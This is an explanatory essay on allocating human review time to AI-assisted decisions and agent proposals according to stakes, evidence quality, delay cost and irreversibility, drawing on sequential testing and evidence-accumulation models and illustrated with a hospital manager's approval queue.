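# Allocating deliberation time to AI-assisted decisions according to their stakes

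## Why does a more careful decision take longer?

In an AI-assisted decision, a person (the reviewer) either decides after seeing an AI system's advice or approves an action proposed by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Reviewers have limited time and some of their decisions matter far more than others, so someone has to decide how much time each one gets. Research in statistics and psychology bears on this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s when to stop collecting evidence, and psychologists have spent more than half a century measuring how people trade speed against accuracy.

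Suppose an operations manager at a small hospital has an hour left in her shift and thirty proposals from an AI agent waiting for approval. Twenty-eight are routine, such as reordering gloves, moving a meeting or renaming a shared folder. Of the other two, one would pay a supplier $40,000 through a new bank account, and the other would delete the only copies of old patient scans to free up storage. If she splits the hour equally, each proposal gets two minutes. If she instead spends 45 seconds on each routine proposal, those take 21 minutes and leave 39 for the payment and the scans. Whether that is a good division depends on how many mistakes the extra minutes prevent and how many more the shorter reviews miss.

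The error cost of a decision (L) is the loss if the decision is wrong, and the decision's stakes are the size of that loss. Stakes depend on the harm and on reversibility, which means how completely, quickly and cheaply someone can undo the action. If the bank can recall the transfer the same afternoon, a phone call can fix a wrong payment. If the money has already moved on, the mistake costs $40,000. Nobody can bring back the scans. The delay cost (c) is the loss for each second the decision takes, for instance because an unpaid supplier stops delivering.

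The time a decision takes can mean either its decision latency or its deliberation time. Decision latency is the whole time from the moment a decision is posed to the moment it takes effect, and deliberation time is the part of the latency in which someone is examining evidence. Suppose the agent posts the deletion proposal at 4:00 pm. The manager reaches it at 4:40, studies the list of files for six minutes and approves it at 4:46. The hospital's software then places a 24-hour hold on the deletion, as it does on every deletion. A hold is an enforced delay before an action takes effect, whether or not anyone examines the action meanwhile. The latency is therefore 24 hours and 46 minutes, while the deliberation time is six minutes. If a colleague studies the list for ten minutes the next morning, deliberation time rises to sixteen minutes and latency stays the same. An auditor who learned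 only that the deletion "took a day" would badly overestimate the care that went into it. A hold can still be worth having when nobody examines the action, but for reasons outside the theory of speed and accuracy, which concerns deliberation.

### Adding up evidence until there is enough

People who wait for more evidence before deciding make fewer mistakes than people who decide sooner. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and it arises because evidence is noisy. Any single piece can be misleading, but the errors in many separate pieces tend to cancel, so taking longer to gather evidence averages out more of the noise. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues noted in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006) that without noise, accuracy would not depend on how much evidence a person demanded before choosing.

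Wald and the statistician George Barnard independently turned this into a procedure in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the manager wants to know whether the agent has listed the right scans for deletion. She checks scans one at a time to decide between two hypotheses, that the list is sound and that it is faulty. Because the hospital's records are messy, a single check comes out clean three times in four if the list is sound and one time in four if it is faulty.

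1. Set a running total to zero and choose two bounds, one above zero and one below.
2. After each check, divide the probability of its result under "sound" by the probability under "faulty". This is the likelihood ratio. Add its logarithm to the total. A clean check has a ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3 and adds 1.10, and a bad check subtracts 1.10.
3. Accept the list if the total has reached the upper bound, reject it if the total has reached the lower bound, and otherwise check another scan.

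The bounds determine the error rates. If α is the probability that she accepts a faulty list and β the probability that she rejects a sound one, Wald's approximate bounds on the likelihood ratio are (1−β)/α at the top and β/(1−α) at the bottom. For error rates of 5 percent each, the upper bound is a ratio of 19, or 2.94 on the logarithmic scale. Since the total moves in steps of 1.10, it first passes 2.94 at 3.30, when she has seen three more clean checks than bad ones. Her actual error rate is therefore 1 in 28, or 3.6 percent, and she makes 5.6 checks on average.

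The jump past the bound is called overshoot. In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out that Wald's bounds assume no overshoot. When overshoot occurs, the two error rates still add up to no more than α+β, but one of them can exceed its target. Bounds of 1/α and β keep both within their targets but require some unnecessary checking.

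Moving the bounds shows the trade-off. If the manager stops at a lead of two checks instead of three, she makes 3.2 checks on average and errs 10 percent of the time. If she waits for a lead of four, she makes 7.8 checks on average and errs 1.2 percent of the time.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among all tests whose two error rates are no higher, the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. For example, a manager who fixed the number of checks in advance and went with the majority would need eleven to get her error rate down to 3.6 percent (nine would leave it at 4.9). The sequential test needs about half as many on average, because most lists become clear early and only the others need many checks.

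The theorem applies only when the checks are independent of one another, there are exactly two hypotheses, and the manager knows how probable each result is under both. The saving is an average, so a particular run can take much longer. The proof does not establish where to put the bounds, which depends on how much harm an error or a delay would do.

### The diffusion decision model

In simple tasks, people's choices and response times look much as if people were adding up noisy evidence until it reached a threshold that triggered a choice, though few compute likelihood ratios in their heads. Psychologists have built a family of evidence-accumulation models on this resemblance. The best known is the diffusion decision model, which Roger Ratcliff put forward in 1978.

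The drift-diffusion model is the sequential test with evidence arriving continuously. As the observations become smaller and more frequent, the steps in the running total merge into a continuous, irregular path. In a short interval dt, the evidence changes by v·dt on average, plus random noise with variance s²·dt. The person gives one answer when the path reaches +a and the other when it reaches −a.

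The evidence rate v (in the literature, the drift rate) is how fast useful evidence builds up. It depends both on how clear the material is and on how well the person processes it. The threshold a is the amount of evidence the person requires, so a higher one means more caution. The starting point is zero for someone who leans neither way, and it sits nearer to one threshold for someone who expects that answer. Non-decision time covers what happens outside the weighing of evidence, such as taking in the screen and pressing the key, and it adds to the measured response time without adding accuracy. (Readers who compare papers should watch the notation: Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, use a for the full distance between the two thresholds, which is 2a in the formulas below.)

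For an unbiased start halfway between the thresholds, Bogacz and colleagues give two short formulas:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

Here exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Set v and s to 1 and raise only the threshold:

| Threshold a | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Mean decision time (seconds) |
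|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 269 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 119 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 4.00 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 adds 1.17 seconds and prevents 101 errors per thousand decisions. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds 1.06 seconds and prevents about 16, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 1.01 seconds and prevents two. Allocation matters because the returns diminish so steeply. Another second helps a great deal when a decision has had almost no attention, but after plenty of attention it is worthwhile only if the error it might prevent is very serious.

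The formulas also combine into one that leaves the threshold out. Write E for the error rate and k for v²/s², which measures information per second. Then

mean decision time = (1 − 2E) · ln((1 − E)/E) / (2k).

For a given error rate, time is inversely proportional to k. Because k contains the square of the evidence rate v, a reviewer who picks up evidence half as fast needs four times as long to reach the same accuracy. In the second row of the table, that means 3.05 seconds instead of 0.76. This is a strong reason to improve the evidence rate, for instance by making the material easier to read, before asking reviewers for more patience. Once errors are rare, each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 1.15/k seconds.

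Stopping at a fixed time gives worse results than stopping at a threshold of evidence. If a person must answer at a fixed time T, the error rate is Φ(−(v/s)√T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With v and s again at 1, a person who must answer at 1.93 seconds errs about 8 percent of the time. A person who stops on reaching a threshold of 2 also takes 1.93 seconds on average but errs only 1.8 percent of the time. The person on the timer would need 4.4 seconds to match that error rate. So splitting the manager's hour equally would waste time even if all thirty proposals carried the same stakes, because she would spend too long on clear cases and too little time on unclear ones. This comparison assumes that she can tell how much evidence she has gathered.

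The formulas also assume that the evidence points the right way on average. Sometimes it does not, for example when the file list carries wrong dates or the agent's summary is persuasive but false. The model represents this with a negative v. When v is −1, a reviewer with a threshold of 1 is wrong 88 percent of the time, and one with a threshold of 2 is wrong 98 percent of the time. The reviewer needs different evidence, because deliberating longer on the same misleading material only makes her more certain of the mistake.

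The simplest form of the model, with an unbiased start, implies that wrong answers take exactly as long as right ones, but in experiments they almost never do. Ratcliff fixed this by letting the evidence rate vary from one decision to the next. In an example from Ratcliff and McKoon, easy decisions take 400 milliseconds and are wrong 5 percent of the time, while hard ones take 600 milliseconds and are wrong 20 percent of the time. Within each kind, errors and correct answers are equally fast. When the two kinds are mixed in equal numbers, errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers 491, because most errors come from the hard decisions.

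For any one proposal, a higher threshold means a longer review and a lower chance of error. Across a whole queue, however, the proposals that took longest may well be the ones the reviewer got wrong most often, because they were the hardest. A log of review times with that pattern would not be evidence that deliberation does harm.

### Racing accumulators

Many studies of people working with automated aids use a different model, the linear ballistic accumulator, introduced by Brown and Heathcote (2008) in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*. Each possible answer has its own accumulator, and the accumulators race independently towards a threshold. Within a single decision, each one rises at a constant speed without noise, so its finishing time is its distance to the threshold divided by its speed. Starting points and speeds vary randomly between decisions. Suppose the right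 answer is "refuse". Its accumulator starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.8 per second, while "approve" starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.5 per second. With a threshold of 1, "approve" finishes in 1.0 second and "refuse" in 1.13, so the reviewer wrongly approves. With a threshold of 1.5, "refuse" wins in 1.75 seconds, ahead of "approve" at 2.0.

A higher threshold removes errors caused by a lucky head start, but not those that occur when the wrong accumulator happens to be faster, so accuracy levels off however long the person waits. (The diffusion model has a similar ceiling once its evidence rate varies enough to be negative on some decisions.) Brown and Heathcote showed that the accumulator model describes data from five earlier experiments. It handles any number of answers, and its equations have exact solutions. Researchers can also give each answer its own threshold, for example to model a reviewer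 who wants more evidence before approving than before refusing.

### Telling caution from ability

A slow reviewer may be careful or may be struggling. These cases should be handled in opposite ways, but average response time doesn't show which is the case. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) lists the explanations that researchers have offered for older people's slower responses. Slower processing, trouble taking in the material, slower movement and more caution would each lengthen the average.

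Choices and decision times together help narrow down why reviewers differ. Suppose two reviewers both average 1.93 seconds of decision time, but one errs 1.8 percent of the time and the other 11.9 percent. With s set to 1, the formulas give the more accurate reviewer an evidence rate of 1 and a threshold of 2, and the other an evidence rate of 0.63 and a threshold of 1.59. The less accurate reviewer is somewhat less cautious, and she also gains much less evidence per second. To match her colleague's accuracy through caution alone, she would have to slow down to an average of 4.9 seconds.

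That calculation assumes that decision time is known. Measured response times also include non-decision time, so two averages aren't enough to estimate all the unknowns. Researchers therefore fit the whole distribution of response times, separately for right and wrong answers, because caution and ability affect it differently. Ratcliff and McKoon report that the slow end of the distribution typically moves about four times as far as the fast end when the evidence rate drops, but only about twice as far when the thresholds move apart.

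Three experiments with students tested whether the model's fitted quantities measure what they are named for. The students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and each experiment changed one thing that should affect one part of the model. When the motion was made harder to see, accuracy fell from 94 to 58 percent, and a change in the evidence rate alone accounted for the data. When 14 students were told to be fast in some blocks of trials and accurate in others, a change in the thresholds alone accounted for the difference. The instruction to be accurate lengthened median times by 120 to 200 milliseconds and raised accuracy by at most six percentage points. When three quarters of the clouds drifted the same way, the students' starting point moved towards the likelier answer. Judging moving dots is very different from deciding on a $40,000 payment, but these results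 are decent evidence that the model can separate the effects of evidence rate, thresholds and starting point.

In the largest application of the diffusion model, von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022) studied age by fitting the model to the responses of 1.2 million people between 10 and 80 years old who had taken an online sorting test. They used neural networks because ordinary fitting methods would have been too slow. Average response times were shortest at around 20 and lengthened steadily from there. In the fitted model, caution and non-decision time also increased from about 20 onwards, while the evidence rate rose until about 30, stayed roughly level until about 60 and only then declined. The longer response times before 60 therefore do not show that thinking had slowed, and an employer who ranked staff by average speed would have marked down middle-aged people for being careful. Because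 the study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, some of the pattern may reflect differences between generations rather than ageing.

Evidence accumulation modelling can help anyone who runs a review process choose the right remedy for errors. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) uses an air-traffic controller as its example. If errors come from poor information on the display, the display needs improving. If the controller has adopted a bad strategy, such as deciding on too little evidence, the controller needs training. If too many tasks compete for the controller's attention, the job needs redesigning. Telling people to take more time addresses only one of these problems.

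### From one second to several minutes

Researchers built these models for very quick choices. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the diffusion model only where average response times are below about 1 to 1.5 seconds and the decision has a single stage, which excludes reasoning tasks. Ratcliff and Rouder suspected in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions* (1998) that much longer decisions consist of several attempts, the first of which may have ended without an answer. The manager spent six minutes with the file list, at least 240 times the limit that Ratcliff and McKoon recommend.

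Later work has tested the standard models on somewhat slower decisions. Boag and colleagues reviewed studies of simulated air-traffic control, driving and ship surveillance, with average response times of 2 to 10 seconds. The models fitted these data closely, and the conclusions agreed with those from faster tasks. They also cite simulations of decisions that deliberately violated the models' single-stage assumption. The models still fitted well and gave sensible answers for average times of up to 7.4 seconds. These results suggest that the models may work for decisions of about ten seconds, but they are little evidence about decisions that take ten minutes.

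The assumptions of evidence-accumulation models are a bigger problem here than the timescale. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes et al., 2025), written by 38 specialists, sets them out. The person must accumulate evidence in one uninterrupted run that ends in one response. The evidence must arrive at a constant average rate, and the person must set the threshold beforehand and keep it fixed. The manager's decision meets none of these assumptions. She reads the list, answers the phone, opens a sample of scans and asks a radiologist about two of them. The radiologist's answer may carry more information than everything before it. At 4:55, with four proposals still to go, she will probably settle for less evidence than she did at 4:10. According to the guide, fitting the standard models to tasks where the evidence or the threshold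 shifts midway can produce misleading estimates.

Applying the theory to reviews that last minutes or days is therefore an argument by analogy, and some parts of the analogy are stronger than others. Wald and Wolfowitz measured the length of a sequential test in observations rather than seconds, and an observation can be a glance or an afternoon's audit. Their result therefore applies wherever the pieces of evidence are roughly independent and the reviewer has some idea how strong each piece is. The claim that people behave like a diffusion process carries over less easily, and so do the numerical estimates. A threshold measured in an experiment with moving dots can't be used to work out how many minutes to spend reviewing a payment.

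Independence is the condition most likely to fail in a long review. If the manager opens a second report that the agent compiled from the same faulty database, she spends another five minutes and learns almost nothing, because the second report repeats the first one's errors. The evidence rate then falls as the review goes on, and extra time prevents fewer errors than the formulas imply. Only measurements on real reviews can show how quickly the rate falls.

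## How much more time should a decision get when more is at stake?

How high the threshold should be depends on what errors and seconds cost. If an error costs L and each second of delay costs c, a decision costs on average

expected loss = L · (error rate) + c · (mean decision time).

Statisticians call this sum the Bayes risk. In 1965, the psychologist Ward Edwards derived the diffusion model threshold that minimizes it, and Bogacz and colleagues rederive his result.

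### The best threshold

Write X for 2va/s². This is the threshold expressed as log odds, so a reviewer who stops at X is right with odds of e^X to 1. The formulas for errors and time become

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^X)

mean decision time = (X/2k) · tanh(X/2).

Now raise X a little. Per unit of X, the error rate falls by 1/(2(1 + cosh X)) and the mean time grows by (X + sinh X)/(2k(1 + cosh X)), where sinh X is (e^X − e^−X)/2 and cosh X is (e^X + e^−X)/2. Dividing one by the other shows that an extra second of average deliberation prevents k/(X + sinh X) errors. Each of those errors would have cost L. The reviewer should therefore keep raising the threshold until the saving from another second has dropped to c, which happens when

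X + sinh X = Lk/c.

The left side climbs steadily from zero, so exactly one threshold satisfies the condition. On the right, L/c is a length of time, namely the number of seconds of delay that would do as much harm as the error. Here are the best times when k is 0.1 per second and c is 1:

| Error cost L | Best mean time (seconds) | Error rate | Expected loss from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 38% | 3.8 |
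| 100 | 11.7 | 6.4% | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 25.9 | 0.52% | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 37.9 | 0.05% | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 49.5 | 0.005% | 5.0 |

Between L = 100 and L = 10,000 the stakes rise a hundredfold and the best time only about threefold. When the stakes are large, sinh X is close to e^X/2 and dwarfs X, so the condition simplifies to

mean decision time ≈ (1/2k) · ln(2Lk/c).

The best time grows roughly with the logarithm of the stakes. Every tenfold rise in L adds about 1.15/k seconds, or 11.5 seconds in the table, which is the time needed to cut the error rate tenfold. The approximation is poor for small stakes. At L = 100 it gives 15 seconds instead of 11.7. A reviewer at the best threshold cuts her error rate in proportion as the stakes rise, so her expected loss from errors, shown in the last column, settles at c/2k.

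The threshold also corresponds to a level of confidence. At L = 100 the reviewer should stop when she is 93.6 percent sure, and at L = 10,000 when she is 99.95 percent sure. The times in the table assume that she starts with no idea whether to approve or refuse. If she knows that 95 percent of such proposals are sound, then according to Bogacz and colleagues she should start her running total at the matching log odds, ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. That is already above the L = 100 threshold of 2.69, so she should approve the low-stakes proposal without studying it. For L = 10,000 the threshold is 7.59, so she still has to gather most of the evidence. Someone must keep checking a sample of the low-stakes proposals, or nobody will notice when the 95 percent figure stops being true.

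### Dividing a fixed amount of time

A reviewer with an hour left may have no obvious value to put on a second, but any second she spends on one proposal is taken from the others. When the total time is fixed, c is the value of a second spent elsewhere, and the earlier condition still holds with the same c for every proposal. The best division gives each proposal time until another second would save the same amount on any of them. Otherwise, she could save more by moving a second from one proposal to another.

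For two decisions with L = 100 and L = 10,000, and k = 0.1 for both, the best times in the table add up to 49.7 seconds. Splitting that total equally gives each decision a mean of 24.8 seconds and an error rate of 0.65 percent, for an expected loss from errors of about 66. If the reviewer instead spends a mean of 11.7 seconds on the first decision and 37.9 on the second, the expected loss falls by five sixths, to about 11, for the same total time.

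Dividing the time in proportion to the stakes does much worse than that. The smaller decision gets half a second and the larger one gets 49.2 seconds, and the expected loss is about 40. Nearly all of that loss comes from the smaller decision, which the reviewer gets wrong 39 percent of the time.

The hospital manager's hour can be worked out in the same way, given some invented figures. Suppose that a mistake on any of the 28 routine proposals costs $50, that a mistake on the payment or the scans costs $40,000, and that k is 0.01 per second throughout. (Half of the proposals are bad in this calculation, which is unkind to the agent.)

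| Division of the hour | Each routine proposal | Payment and scans, each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | $4,970 |
| Manager's plan | 45 seconds | 19.5 minutes | $266 |
| Best | 95 seconds | 7.8 minutes | $132 |

Her plan is far better than equal shares, but it gives the payment too much time. After eight minutes on the payment, she has almost nothing left to gain from it and would do better to return to the gloves and the meetings. This conclusion depends on the invented value of k. If evidence about the payment came in more slowly than evidence about the gloves, the payment would need more than eight minutes.

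### Stakes alone are the wrong guide

The condition contains the product Lk, so a decision with high stakes and a decision with rich evidence can call for the same threshold. They do not call for the same time. Keep L at 100 and c at 1, and change only how fast the reviewer learns:

| k (per second) | Best mean time (seconds) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 11.7 | 6.4% |
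| 0.01 | 5.9 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 49% |

As the evidence gets weaker, the best deliberation time rises and then falls, so moderately hard decisions warrant the most time. When the evidence is very clear, a glance is enough. When k is 0.001, the reviewer learns almost nothing by looking longer, so she should stop in under a second, with an error rate close to that of a coin toss. Bogacz and colleagues show that the best time is at most about 0.136 · L/c, whatever the evidence rate, which is 13.6 seconds here. It reaches this maximum when the reviewer errs 13.5 percent of the time.

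A short review is therefore ambiguous even if the reviewer does everything right, since she may have found the case obvious or hopeless. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) makes the related point that response time alone may not be a reliable measure of complexity in economic experiments, where researchers often take slow choices as a sign of a difficult problem.

Giving up quickly is the best use of the reviewer's time, but it leaves an expected loss of about 49, most of which a better process could avoid. If someone supplies evidence that raises k from 0.001 to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 18, including delay. A colleague who knows something the reviewer doesn't can have the same effect. Refusing can also reduce the expected loss, because approving and refusing rarely carry the same risk. For example, a wrong approval might cause a loss of 100, and a wrong refusal a loss of only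 5 because the agent can ask again tomorrow. If each decision has a 50% chance of being wrong, refusing immediately has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 50 for approving.

Hard cases can still deserve a lot of time when enough is at stake. With k still at 0.001 but L at 10,000, the best mean time is almost 20 minutes, and the reviewer still errs 6.4 percent of the time. Better evidence is worth even more at these stakes. With k at 0.1, she would reach a far lower error rate in 38 seconds.

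Delay costs pull the other way. Imagine that the hospital's agent detects patient records leaving the network and proposes to cut the connection. A wrong decision costs 10,000, and every second of hesitation costs 100 because the records keep flowing. The ratio L/c is the same as for a decision with L = 100 and c = 1, so the reviewer should take 11.7 seconds on average and accept an error rate of 6.4 percent. In a fire or a cyberattack, the stakes and the cost of delay tend to rise together, and if both rise a hundredfold the best time does not change at all. A rule that simply gave high-stakes decisions more time would be dangerous in such cases. (An action that nobody can undo has a further claim on time, because information may turn up later that would have changed the decision. The formula leaves that out.)

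### Why the threshold should fall as time passes

So far the reviewer has kept to one threshold for evidence. That is the best policy if delay does harm at a constant rate, there is no deadline, and she knows how informative the evidence is. If there is a deadline, or she doesn't know how informative the evidence is, she should usually accept weaker evidence as time passes.

The reason is easiest to see when the manager checking the list of scans has a deadline. Each check points the right way three times in four, and she has seen one more clean result than bad, so she is 75 percent sure that the list is sound. If she has time for only one more check, she may as well skip it. A clean result would confirm what she already thinks, and a bad one would bring her back to even odds, so her overall chance of error is 25 percent either way. If she has time for two more checks, continuing can lower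 it to 15.6 percent. A lead of one clean result is therefore enough to stop just before the deadline but may not be enough earlier.

*Time-varying decision boundaries* reports that Rapoport and Burkheimer found falling thresholds of this kind when the maximum number of observations is known. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu extended the result to deadlines that the decider knows only roughly, proving that the best thresholds then move towards each other and eventually meet. In their simulations, the gap between the thresholds narrowed sooner when the deadline was more uncertain, because it might arrive at any moment. The gap also narrowed sooner when the penalty for missing the deadline was larger, but only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty.

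Frazier and Yu's proof needs two conditions that an approval process can easily violate. First, the longer the reviewer has waited, the more likely the deadline must be to arrive soon. If a supplier will either withdraw an offer at five o'clock or leave it open until Friday, then once five o'clock passes with the offer still open, the reviewer has more time and can again require stronger evidence. Second, missing the deadline must be at least as bad as guessing. An approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action of an AI agent before it runs, might lapse into a refusal if nobody answers. When a lapse does little harm, letting the time run out can be better than answering, and Frazier and Yu note that the thresholds may then widen instead of narrowing.

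Uncertainty about difficulty has a similar effect even without a deadline. A reviewer who is still close to even odds after ten minutes on a file has learned that it is probably one of the hard ones, so further study is likely to be slow and may not be worth the time. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) analyses this problem for a person choosing between two options of unknown value. If she knows how far apart the values are and only has to find out which option is better, a constant threshold is best, because a long run of inconclusive evidence is just bad luck and in effect returns her to the start. If she does not know how far apart they are, the same run suggests that the options are about equally good, so little depends on the choice and she should stop. The difference in estimated value that she requires before choosing therefore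 falls steadily towards zero over time.

How long a buyer should study her options also depends on how much such options usually differ in value. Fudenberg and colleagues compare choosing a house with choosing lunch. Even if two particular houses differ in value by no more than two particular lunches, the buyer should expect to spend longer on the houses, because houses usually differ more and she can't know beforehand that these two don't.

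In most approvals, unlike a choice between houses, the manager knows the cost of an error but not the quality of the evidence. If the $40,000 is going to a fraudster, approving it is a costly mistake however unclear the paperwork is. This is closer to the problem in *The cost of accumulating evidence in perceptual decision making* (Drugowitsch et al., 2012). Thresholds fall in that case too, but Fudenberg and colleagues expect them to fall more slowly, because an inconclusive review suggests only that more study will reveal little, not that the choice is unimportant. After a long, inconclusive review, the manager should pick either of two equally good glove suppliers, but if the doubt is about the bank account, she should ask someone who can find out more. A model with two answers does not include that option.

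If reviewers can't tell beforehand which cases are hard, they have to use the same falling threshold for all of them. Drugowitsch et al. therefore predicted that the urgency of a decision, meaning how fast the threshold drops, should not depend on the difficulty of the individual case. If a cue indicates difficulty beforehand, reviewers can set a separate threshold for each kind of case from the start. An AI system's stated confidence might serve as such a cue if it tracks difficulty well enough.

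Falling thresholds make reviews harder to audit. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that, over many choices, a person who follows the best policy and has accurate expectations will never be more accurate in her slow decisions than in her fast ones. An auditor who finds more mistakes among the slow decisions in a queue of mixed difficulty therefore can't conclude from this alone that the reviewer decided badly.

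### Correct decisions per hour

Much of the research on speed and accuracy uses a different goal, which is to make as many correct decisions as possible in a given time. This reward rate is

reward rate = (share of correct decisions) / (mean decision time + gap),

where the gap D is the time between finishing one decision and starting to weigh the next. From the analysis by Bogacz and colleagues, the threshold that maximises it satisfies

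X + e^X − 1 = 2kD.

The condition no longer depends on the error cost L, only on how fast the reviewer learns and how long she must wait for the next case. With k at 0.1 and a gap of five seconds, she should decide in half a second and be wrong 39 percent of the time. As the gap shrinks to zero, the best policy is to guess at once, because she can make an unlimited number of guesses and half will be right. Maximizing the number of correct answers is a reasonable goal for a student who earns a coin for each one, but it would be disastrous for a person approving payments. A manager who pays reviewers by the number of proposals they get right comes close to setting that goal.

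When errors carry a penalty, the threshold depends on the stakes again. In the version Bogacz and colleagues analyse, it depends on the ratio of the penalty to the reward, so raising the reward for correct decisions without changing the penalty favours faster decisions. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* reports the same asymmetry from a reward-rate model, where larger rewards lower the threshold and larger penalties raise it. Bonuses for good reviews and penalties for bad ones are therefore not interchangeable, even when the amounts are equal.

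When both stakes and difficulty vary, the reward rate also measures how much reward a person forgoes by spending longer on one decision. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2016), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, designed a task around this idea. Participants watched a canoe drift back and forth and judged which side it would eventually reach. In easy trials, the canoe moved toward the correct side on 65 percent of its steps, and participants won or lost 20 coins. In hard trials, it did so on only 51 percent of its steps, and they won or lost one coin. Participants had one-minute blocks to collect as many coins as they could, so every second spent on a hard trial delayed the next easy one.

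The best strategy counts each second as a loss of coins, at the highest average rate a participant could earn them, and this rate serves as c. By the formula for k, participants gained information roughly 250 times more slowly on a hard trial than on an easy one. A hard trial also paid a twentieth as much, so the best threshold was much lower for hard trials. A student faces the same problem in an exam whose first question is hard and carries few marks.

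If each error is weighted by the loss it causes and c equals the best achievable rate, maximising the rate and minimising expected loss give the same thresholds. In practice, the choice between them depends on whether finishing early brings in more work of the same value. It did in the canoe task, where another trial was always ready. The manager, however, has thirty proposed payments to review, and finishing early gives her only some spare time at the end of the shift. Minimising expected loss therefore describes her position better, with the value of time set by her own queue.

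### When the inputs are guesses

The manager has to guess the values of L, k and c, and some wrong guesses do much more harm than others.

Because time depends on the logarithm of the stakes, a rough estimate of L is often good enough, particularly if it is too high rather than too low. For the decision with L = 10,000, k = 0.1 and c = 1, the best threshold gives a total expected loss of 43 from errors and delay. Overestimating L tenfold makes the reviewer spend 11.6 seconds too long and raises the total to 50, while underestimating it tenfold saves 12 seconds but raises the total to 78. Bogacz and colleagues found the same asymmetry for the reward rate: a threshold that is somewhat too high lowers the reward rate less than one that is too low by the same amount. A reviewer who is unsure of the stakes of a single decision should therefore set the threshold somewhat high.

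That advice fails when total time is fixed, because only relative stakes matter. If every department marks its proposals as critical, the losses assigned to errors all rise together, the value of each minute rises with them, and the division of the hour stays the same. If only one department exaggerates, it takes time from the others. People who submit proposals are therefore poor judges of L, and so is an agent whose success is measured by how many of its proposals are approved.

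Mistakes about the evidence rate are more serious. Suppose the reviewer believes that k is 0.1, but the evidence rate v is only half of what she thinks, which makes k 0.025. She sets her threshold for L = 10,000 as before and stops when she feels 99.95 percent sure. Her actual error rate is 2.2 percent, more than forty times what she believes, and her total expected loss is 292, compared with 144 at the best threshold. She can't detect the mistake from her own confidence, because that confidence is based on the same misjudged evidence. She could find it only by checking how past decisions turned out, and the highest-stakes decisions are usually too rare to provide many outcomes.

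The delay cost is also hard to pin down, because it can change from minute to minute. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that if this cost may vary over time in any way, the theory of optimal stopping is consistent with essentially any pattern of choices and decision times. Some possible delay cost would therefore justify any hurried review. Anyone judging whether reviewers spend their time well has to settle the delay cost before looking at how long they took.

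## When does irreversibility justify waiting?

Reviewers can get some evidence about a decision just by waiting, for instance until a colleague comes back from leave or an audit finishes. A reviewer who has already approved an action can still use this evidence if the action can be undone. Approving an irreversible action therefore gives up the chance to act on later evidence, and a comparison of the action's expected benefit and expected harm leaves out that loss.

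### The value of waiting for news

Economists first worked out this cost for forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or log it. As Sunstein (2008) explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, they argued that it is worth paying something to wait for missing information, because logging ends any chance of keeping the forest. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

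The hospital manager's old scans show how this works over two periods. Suppose that deleting them now saves $5,000 in storage fees, and deleting them next month saves $4,600. There is a 10 percent chance that the hospital will need them, and if they are gone by then it loses $40,000. An audit due within the month will settle whether it needs them. On average, her options are worth:

- delete now: 5,000 − 0.1 × 40,000 = $1,000
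- keep the scans for good: $0
- wait for the audit and delete only if nobody needs them: 0.9 × 4,600 = $4,140

Deleting the scans today is the better of the first two options. But waiting is worth $3,140 more, because the manager keeps most of the savings and avoids the loss.

Sunstein quotes three conditions from Fisher's later work: the costs or benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the options is irreversible. If the audit never produces an answer, the manager gains nothing by waiting and loses $400 in fees. Waiting is worth the fees if there is more than an 11 percent chance that the answer arrives within the month. If a vault holds copies that the hospital can restore for $1,000, she would delete the scans whatever the audit found, so she should delete them today. Waiting must also be reversible, meaning that she can still delete the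 scans next month.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that a firm should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) reports simulations in which the value of waiting is large under reasonable assumptions. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, develop the idea into a general theory by analogy with financial options. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, they count the lost option to wait as part of the cost of an irreversible investment.

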